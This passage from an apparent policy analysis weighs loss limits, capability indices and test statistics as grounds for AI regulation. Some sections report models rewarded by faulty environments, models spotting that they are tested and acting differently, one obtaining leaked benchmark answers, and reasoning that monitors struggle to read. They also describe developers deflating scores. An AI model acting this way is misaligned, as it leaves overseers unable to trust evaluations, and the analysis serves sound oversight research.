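Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 cannot be compared with GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to tell which model predicts text better. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code. The companies also split the code into tokens differently.

oaoage reports that only the slopes can. Even slopes need some adjustment, because a fall of 0.01 is a much larger share of 0.28 than of 0.90. There may be a fault within OpenAI's own series as well. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change in how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which case the older models' figures would not be on the same scale as the newer ones.

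A shared test would probably remove most of this problem. Ivanov tested each model on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. The three sets of results agreed closely, and his estimate hardly depended on which one he used. But a shared test would still not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

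### What loss predicts well

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 support him. The table lists Anthropic's models from highest to lowest loss, using values that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
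| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only Opus 5.5 and the August model are in the wrong order. Loss seems to rank models well when one company builds them within a few months of each other and presumably gives them similar later training. But the same company's three Sonnet models, released over a longer period, gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

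Loss also still distinguishes between models that have mastered the available tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, early enough to prepare for a stronger model.

Loss cannot show which abilities a stronger model will have. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower loss suggests a considerably stronger model, but a regulator could not infer from it that the model would help a novice grow a virus. Loss is therefore much more useful as a reason to start testing than as a reason to require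 biological safeguards.

### Lower loss and bad behaviour

A model's danger also depends on how it behaves, and Kaplan suggests that a lower loss may improve behaviour. A developer that could not pretrain a stronger model would probably give a smaller one much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to maximise its reward rather than do what its developers intended. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

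Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through later training at the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. But the comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

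However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan expects the models that companies use as monitors to improve along with the models they monitor, and considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk. The four scores are too weak to show that he is right about the risk, but they give a regulator reason to worry that a limit on loss could push developers towards a kind of training that nobody has shown to be safer.

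### What public benchmarks leave out

Test scores reflect all of a model's training, because developers can test the finished model. But they can be good evidence of danger only if the questions concern dangerous things. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well public benchmarks cover the model characteristics in the EU's Code of Practice. It used a list of 13 capabilities, such as hacking and evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as discrimination and making things up.

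One study used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to a list of 22 AI capabilities and tendencies. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check whether the matching was reliable. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The other twenty items on the list accounted for the remaining 7.2%. No question tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

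Some of this gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, which at least bear on AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biological tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The general-knowledge test MMLU supplied 59% of the questions. The study therefore shows little about the specialised tests that developers now use to look for dangerous abilities, but it is a strong argument against basing a safety threshold on the general benchmarks that companies publish with new models.

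Even safety benchmarks may not track dangerous capability. Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that high scores on such tests are often explained by a model's general ability and scale rather than by any deliberate safety feature. A regulator who relied on these scores could reward a model for being more capable.

### How quickly tests wear out

Specialised tests cover the right subjects but soon become too easy. No model had completed the simulated 32-step network attack before 2026, but by that September, completing it no longer distinguished the most capable models. By then Mythos 5.1 had also scored above the marks Anthropic had set for two virology tasks, and scores on tests of biological attack planning were already near the maximum.

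A simple model of test scores shows why this matters. Give each AI model an ability θ and each test a difficulty *b*, and suppose that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

The table shows the expected scores on an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard test with a difficulty of 4.

| Model's ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
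| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

When a model's ability increases from 4 to 6, its score on the hard test rises by 38 points. On the easy test it rises by less than two points, which could be noise. A regulator who used only the easy test would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

A threshold on a saturated test can still be valid. If a score of 50% marks the point where a model needs biological safeguards, every later model needs them too, and the regulator can stop arguing about it. But the regulator can't use that test to identify the point at which those safeguards stop being enough. That requires a harder test, which somebody has to build before the models that can pass it arrive.

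### What a composite index gains

An index reduces this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarises the method Anthropic adapted, describes an index built with item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates models' abilities and tests' difficulties together. The equation above is a basic version. A model that scores 98% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one has an ability of 4. If it has taken only the hard test, the estimate is still 4, though less certain. Researchers can therefore add new tests as old ones become too easy, and still compare models that took different tests.

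An index also reflects reinforcement learning, which is why it separates o1 from GPT-4o. It is therefore a better guide than loss to what a finished model can do. But Kaplan's comparison uses the index to judge loss, so it assumes the index is right. Other measures sometimes give different results from the index and from one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in only three.

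The uncertainty in the scores is also large compared with the differences between rival models. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.71 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48. A limit at 162 would restrict Claude Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, even though their scores differ by less than one point. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the usual rate.

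A law would also have to specify which version of the index it meant. Fable 5 scores 162.48 on Epoch AI's version and 169.9 on Anthropic's. Anthropic's numbers have apparently shifted too, since its September system card listed Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, while Kaplan's December figures put Fable 5.1 at 174.6. The choice of tests, the settings for each model and later recalculations can change a score, so a limit of 170 means little until somebody specifies them.

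An index also doesn't show why ability has increased, which matters for any limit on how much AI speeds up its own development. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, looks at each company's best scores separately and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had produced the same jump at OpenAI a year earlier. The index scores fit either explanation.

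A combined index still misses any ability that none of its tests measure, such as whether a model can evade its monitors. The method also assumes that one general ability explains most of the results, an assumption that is weakest for specialised models. Suppose a developer trains a modest model on years of virology laboratory records. The model scores 140 on the index but can work out why a novice's experiment failed, while a general model that scores 150 cannot. A limit of 145 would restrict the general model and let the virology model through, and a regulator would need a test of practical virology to find the mistake.

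## How much test results can prove

A regulator with a good test of practical virology still has to decide how far to trust the scores. Suppose the test has 200 questions, and a model takes it that could answer exactly half of all the questions experts might reasonably ask. The 200 on the test may happen to include a few more that the model can answer, or a few fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then has a standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, of

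standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on 200 questions is √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The model will score between 46.5% and 53.5% about two times in three, and between 43% and 57% about 19 times in 20.

### Scores close to the line

The hypothetical model that was exempt from safeguards because it scored 48% could easily have a true success rate above the rule's 50% threshold. With 200 questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 55%, so the score doesn't settle whether the model needs safeguards. JCGM (2012), the international committee that writes guidance on measurement, warns of the same problem in product testing, where the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% when a measured value is very close to a limit.

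Chance matters much less when a model's true success rate is further from the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score below a 50% threshold only about twice in a thousand tests. But each new model is usually somewhat better than the last, so sooner or later one will come close to any threshold.

Testers can reduce the error by asking more questions, but halving it takes four times as many. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 questions. Testers can also have the model answer each question several times, since it may be right on one try and wrong on the next. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question would cut the standard error on this test from 3.5 points to 2.5. More repetition would not bring it much below 2, because the rest of the error comes from the choice of questions.

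The regulator could remove even that error by defining the line as a score on these 200 questions. The rule would then be very precise, but it would no longer be about a model's overall ability in virology.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the formula's estimate. A virology test with ten questions about each experiment could likewise produce a score that looks much more precise than it is.

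### What a safety margin costs

Regulators in other fields handle measurement error by moving the point at which they act. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. This margin protects the driver, but a regulator who fears misses more than false alarms needs a margin in the other direction, so that it acts before the measured value reaches the limit. JCGM calculates that if this margin is two standard uncertainties, the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit is at most 2.3%.

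On the 200-question test, two standard errors are about seven points, so the regulator would require safeguards at a score of 43% or higher instead of 50%. The table shows how often models of different ability would need safeguards under each rule, based on the normal approximation.

| True success rate | Safeguards from 50% | Safeguards from 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 45% | 8% | 72% |
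| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 55% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

If the danger begins at 50%, the margin almost eliminates the 8% chance of missing a model at 55%, but it raises the chance of a false alarm for a model at 45% from 8% to 72%. A test with 800 questions gives the same protection with a margin of only 3.5 points, and the chance of a false alarm for the model at 45% is then about 20%.

Developers leave margins too, though not only for sampling error. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safety and security measures before a model reaches the capability levels in its framework, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close.

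### Small tests

Many of the most relevant tests have far fewer than 200 questions, because each task is expensive to write and run. The usual error bars are misleading for tests this small. If a model fails all of ten tasks, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true success rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The paper recommends methods that remain reliable on small samples, such as the Wilson interval.

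Ten attempts at the simulated 32-step network attack give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, which gives a Wilson interval from 6% to 51%. Mythos Preview succeeded six times, which gives an interval from 31% to 83%. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 28%.

METR's time-horizon measurements have the same problem on a larger scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Legal limits of two hours and twenty hours would both fall inside that interval.

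Adding long tasks made METR's estimates more precise for a while. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubling the number that take people eight hours or more. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval from 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the existing tasks.

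These intervals cover only some of the possible errors. METR has to fit a curve to test results to estimate a time horizon, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. A regulator who used a time horizon as the threshold would have to specify the curve and the task list in the rule.

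### Proving that a danger is absent

A developer who wants to release a model without safeguards usually has to show that something doesn't happen. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor methods or stopped too soon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test proves when it finds nothing.

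Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of the test prompts, which would be an elevated risk, or it does so at some lower, acceptable rate *rp*. Kaur mostly sets *r* at 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The chance that one prompt produces no harm is 1 − *p* for the risky model and 1 − *rp* for the acceptable one. For *n* independent prompts, each chance is raised to the power *n*. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result, which is how much more probable that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not:

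likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

Assessors multiply their odds of danger (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety) by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Suppose the regulator wants the ratio to be no higher than some target *τ*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

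The approximation holds when harm is rare, and it implies that a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures for *r* = 0.5 are below.

| Clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

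An assessor might start with a 50% estimate of the chance of elevated risk. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts would lower that estimate to 33%, and 458 would lower it to 9%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for both tests. At a harm rate of 0.1%, however, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77 and would lower the estimate to 44%.

The choice of *r* matters far less than the rarity of the harm. If "acceptable" meant a tenth of the elevated rate instead of half, the number of prompts would fall from 138 to 77, and no choice of *r* could bring it below 69.

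Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Below a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result would not halve the odds. That rate could still matter, since a service that received a million such requests would give about 14 harmful answers. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates.

The limit of 100,000 is also an assumption. It seems low for short questions that another model can mark, and far too high for tasks that run for hours. Independence is probably harder to achieve. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates. If each template supplies ten prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, 100,000 prompts carry about as much information as 53,000 unrelated ones.

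Whether a single harmful answer is evidence of elevated risk depends on how often a risky model would give one. If the risky model's harm rate is 1%, testers should expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, compared with between two and three from the acceptable model, so seeing only one is evidence for the acceptable rate. If the risky model's rate is 0.1%, a single harmful answer is evidence of elevated risk, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the acceptable rate. If the regulator instead wants to know whether the model can produce a working weapon design at all, one reproduced success practically settles the question, while hundreds of failures are very weak evidence that it can't.

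All these figures describe only the prompts on the test. Real attackers may ask for other things in other ways, so a clean test sets no limit on harm in actual use unless there is some reason to think real requests resemble the test prompts. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, gives conditions under which a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. A developer would still have to show that its own tests met those conditions.

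### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats the same problem as a one-sided statistical test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. Doubt therefore counts against release, as it did in Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.

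A tester who sees no successes needs 299 trials to rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Ten failed attempts at the 32-step attack rule out only success rates above 26%. Running that attack 299 times with the full budget of 100 million tokens per attempt would take about 30 billion tokens.

A strict test can also fail to clear an acceptable model. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would get through 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time. Testing more abilities calls for even stricter tests, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten abilities and a total error of 5%, each ability needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

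Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose that testers check after each trial whether the evidence is strong enough to stop, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

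### Better tests instead of more prompts

For rare harms, regulators do better with a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones than with more prompts. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing procedure finds the harm in a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds it in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing in *n* independent runs is

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

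Kaur imagines a red-team campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's earlier behaviour, with *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that.

A campaign that breaks almost any model provides much weaker evidence. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures together give a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Testers who report only an overall success rate leave out how the rate differs between dangerous and acceptable models, which readers need to interpret the result.

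These rates are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate *q*₁, testers need a model they know has the dangerous ability, so they can measure how often the procedure finds it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Testers must also count an expert's hundred prompts, each building on the last, as one campaign rather than a hundred independent trials.

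### Multiplying several results

The simplest way to combine several test results into a composite judgement is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose a model passes four tests: a quiz, a simulated laboratory task, a red-team exercise and a trial with novices. Assume for simplicity that a safe model always passes each test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then the chance that a dangerous model passes, shown in the second column of the table.

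| Test | Chance a dangerous model passes | Same chance if elicitation was good | Same chance if elicitation was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 50% | 44% | 100% |
| Laboratory task | 40% | 33% | 100% |
| Red team | 20% | 11% | 100% |
| Novice trial | 50% | 44% | 100% |
| **All four** | **2% if independent** | **0.7%** | **100%** |

If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has a 2% chance of passing all four (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5). The results cut the odds of danger fiftyfold, so an assessor who initially put the probability of danger at 50% would lower it to about 2%.

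Suppose that all four tests used the same set-up of the model, and that there is a 10% chance this set-up was too weak to bring out the ability, in which case a dangerous model would pass every test. The chances in the third column are slightly lower than those in the second, to keep each test on its own exactly as good as before. A dangerous model then passes all four with probability 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.7%. The odds that the model is dangerous fall only about ninefold, and the assessor's final estimate of that probability is nearly 10% instead of 2%.

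The red team alone would have cut the odds fivefold, so the other three tests together cut them by less than a further factor of two. More tests with the same set-up could never cut the odds more than tenfold, because they would all be wrong together in one case in ten. To do better, the assessor has to check the elicitation or find evidence that does not depend on it.

A 10% chance of weak elicitation is plausible. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. No margin for sampling error would have covered that gap. Testers have since learned a lot about elicitation, but *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support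 their claims* still argued in 2025 that developers underestimated their models in this way and shared too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

Safety engineers faced this problem well before AI developers did. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a safety system with two lines of evidence, a run of tests without failures and a proof that the software met its specification. A wrong specification would make the proof worthless, and would also make it more likely that testers were using the wrong standard to recognise a failure. In a plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. For two arguments that each justify 90% confidence to justify 99% together, the second would have to cut the doubt left by the first to a tenth.

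Littlewood and Wright also found cases where supportive evidence lowers confidence, although they don't know whether this happens with real experts. It could plausibly happen in AI assessments. If a new model failed all 300 tasks on a hacking test when weaker models had solved a third of them, a sensible assessor would suspect the test and might then trust its other results less.

Even independent results should not always be multiplied in this way. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish between different kinds of evidence about the same concern, which can raise confidence, and claims that must all be true for an argument to work, which lower it because any of them could be wrong. A safety case with four necessary steps, each 95% certain, justifies about 81% confidence if the doubts are independent and possibly only 80% if they are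 not. Bloomfield and Rushby think such calculations are too pessimistic for general use and would check an argument's logic before putting numbers on it.

### How likely danger must be before a regulator acts

A probability of danger does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *P* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C*_fa the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of a miss. Requiring safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*_fa, since they are wasted if the model is safe. Not requiring them has an expected cost of *P* × *C*_miss. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

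*P* > *C*_fa / (*C*_fa + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the probability that a model is harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. This includes a model that is 98% likely to be harmless.

Whether the developer needs safeguards can depend on whether the four tests are independent. An assessor who initially gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous would lower that to 0.2% if the tests are independent, and the developer could release the model without safeguards. If the tests share the flaw, the probability falls only to 1.2%, which is still over the threshold. An assessor who started at 50% would require safeguards in both cases.

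Under this rule, the regulator should set a bright line at the score where the probability of danger reaches 1%, which may be much lower than the score where danger becomes more likely than not. This margin follows from the relative harms of the two errors, so it needs no separate justification. The probability at which the regulator should act also depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. If holding a model back does 20 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, and missing a dangerous model is as harmful as before, the regulator should act at about 17%. If crossing the line leads only to an assessment, and missing a dangerous model does 9,999 times as much harm as an unnecessary assessment, the regulator should act at 0.01%.

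A bright line treats all models with the same score as equally likely to be dangerous. A composite judgement can adjust that probability for each model, provided that the panel asks whether danger is unlikely enough to clear it. A panel that clears a model whenever it finds no convincing evidence of danger is applying something like a 50% threshold to a decision that calls for 1%.

Panels could avoid ambiguous wording by writing down a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Numbers can also mislead. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

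An AI regulator would have to guess most of the inputs. Nobody knows whether a miss is 9, 99 or 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and those ratios put the threshold for safeguards at 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively. The 1.2% probability of danger that remains after the four tests would justify safeguards under the two higher ratios but not under the lowest. The likelihood ratios are also guesses until someone runs the tests on models known to be dangerous.

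An assessor's starting probability can matter more than the test. Suppose safeguards are required above a probability of 1%. After the 520 clean prompts, at a harm rate of 0.1%, an assessor who began at 5% would end at 3.9% and still require safeguards, while one who began at 0.5% would end at about 0.4% and still not require them. If one of Kaur's discriminating campaigns found nothing, the more worried assessor would drop to 0.6%, and neither would require safeguards.

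## Gaming a line and gaming a judgement

A clean test result is weaker evidence if somebody wanted it to be clean. Developers often do, because safeguards cost money and put off some customers. Assessors who work for the developer may favour the same result without noticing. Recent models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may perform differently when they do.

### Goodhart's law

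Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to hit a target on it. Suppose that

score = real ability + test-specific skill

Test-specific skill covers anything that changes the score without changing what the model could do for an attacker, such as practice with the question format or the quality of the testers' set-up. When nothing depends on the score, this part of it varies by only a few points. Once a regulator requires safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more, developers find that they can easily lower it by up to 12 points.

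| Model | Real ability | Score before the rule | Score after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| C | 53 | 54 | 48 |
| D | 58 | 57 | 48 |
| E | 70 | 72 | 60 |

Before the rule, the test ranks all five models correctly. Afterwards, C and D score only one point more than B, although D's real ability is 11 points higher than B's, and the rule doesn't require safeguards for either C or D. It still requires them for E, whose developer cannot get its score below the line. If the regulator knew that developers could hide at most 12 points, it could lower the line to 38 and catch C and D. A and B would then need safeguards too, unless their developers also lowered their scores, which they could easily do.

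Developers usually want high scores, which help to sell models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that companies had tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. A line on dangerous ability gives developers a reason to want low scores instead. Where a high score counts as safe, they still have a reason to train on the test. For instance, a developer that had to pass an honesty benchmark could train its model on similar questions until the model answered those honestly, without making it more honest elsewhere.

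Scores can also rise without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a public test of finding obscure information online. Answers to the test had leaked into papers and blog posts, and in some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the protected answers. Its score then overstated its ability to search, although a regulator might reasonably worry more about a model that can do this.

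### Staying under a line

The simplest way to get a low score is to use a weak test set-up. Honest testers can do this by accident, as the GPT-4 Turbo hacking test suggests, and an auditor who sees only the score can't tell whether the weak set-up was careless or deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues describe another way, in which a developer reports results only for the model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refuses virology questions will fail a virology test it could have passed, and it will look much more capable once somebody finds a way round the refusals.

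A developer can also change a measure directly. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan described several ways to make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how it reduces the step size near the end of a run, add a second training objective, or let the format of the evaluation text drift from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so these changes do almost no harm to the developer's business. Making a general capability index look worse would do more harm, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an audit is more likely to expose a lie.

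In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues gave an extreme example, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite.

An auditor would spot that at once, but a milder version is harder to detect. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is of a rare kind, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens far too little probability, so that −ln *p* for them is 50 instead of 5. The average loss rises by 45 / 1,000, or 0.045. The developer could then report a loss of 0.725 for a model whose true loss is 0.68, and the model would appear not to have reached the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. This would hide about three and a half months of progress at the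 rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal anything the developer had hidden. They also doubt that "gaming" always has a clear meaning. A company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to split text into tokens in an unusual way, even though the change raises its reported loss. Someone would then have to judge whether the change was legitimate, so even a bright line on loss would need a composite judgement in such cases.

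### Moving effort to what the line leaves out

A developer can obey a line completely and still defeat its purpose. In Kaplan's main example, as reported by 机器之心, a company under a loss limit might give a smaller model much more reinforcement learning. It might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with higher loss may be capable too. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still smarter systems despite the cap.

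No limit on loss has been in force, so nobody has seen how companies respond to one. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, which shows that companies can use reinforcement learning to make models more capable without breaching such a limit. Whether a limit would make them use it more depends on how much they already spend on it. Larsen and colleagues would adopt the limit anyway, whereas Kaplan thinks the heavier reinforcement learning would be the greater risk.

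### Choosing what the assessors see

A composite judgement has no fixed threshold to stay below, so a developer who wants a particular answer has to influence the evidence or the people weighing it. Selective reporting is the most effective method. Suppose a safe model passes each of eight tests 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes each 50% of the time, independently. A new model passes four and fails four, and its developer publishes only the passes. Readers who think there were only four tests calculate a likelihood ratio of (0.5 / 0.9)^4, or about 0.1, and cut their odds of danger tenfold. The four failures have a ratio of (0.5 / 0.1)^4, or 625, so readers who saw all eight results would raise their odds of danger about sixtyfold.

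McCaslin and colleagues give examples of this from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. The practices they document in AI are milder. Developers often omit basic details of method from model reports, claim that a model beats the "human average" without defining which humans, or compare it with out-of-date scores for rival models. The last practice comes from reports on general ability, and McCaslin and colleagues warn only that similar problems might appear in safety reports.

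A developer can also publish everything yet run tests that have little chance of finding a problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of how much AI helps people do harmful tasks, including trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. If a model doubles novices' success rate from 15% to 30%, a trial with 20 people in each group will fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in five, and the company can then truthfully announce that it found none.

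Developers have similar freedom in choosing experts. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report which found that biosecurity specialists differ widely over how much danger AI adds. The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 also disagreed sharply. A company could fill a panel with qualified, sincere experts who all think AI adds little danger, or who all think it adds a lot. Nobody has shown that a developer picked its experts for their views, but outsiders would find such selection very hard to detect.

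Vague criteria make a judgement easier to game, because assessors can decide what "significant" or "meaningful" help means after they have seen the results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a related practice called *safetywashing*, in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in general ability as progress on safety. It works because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

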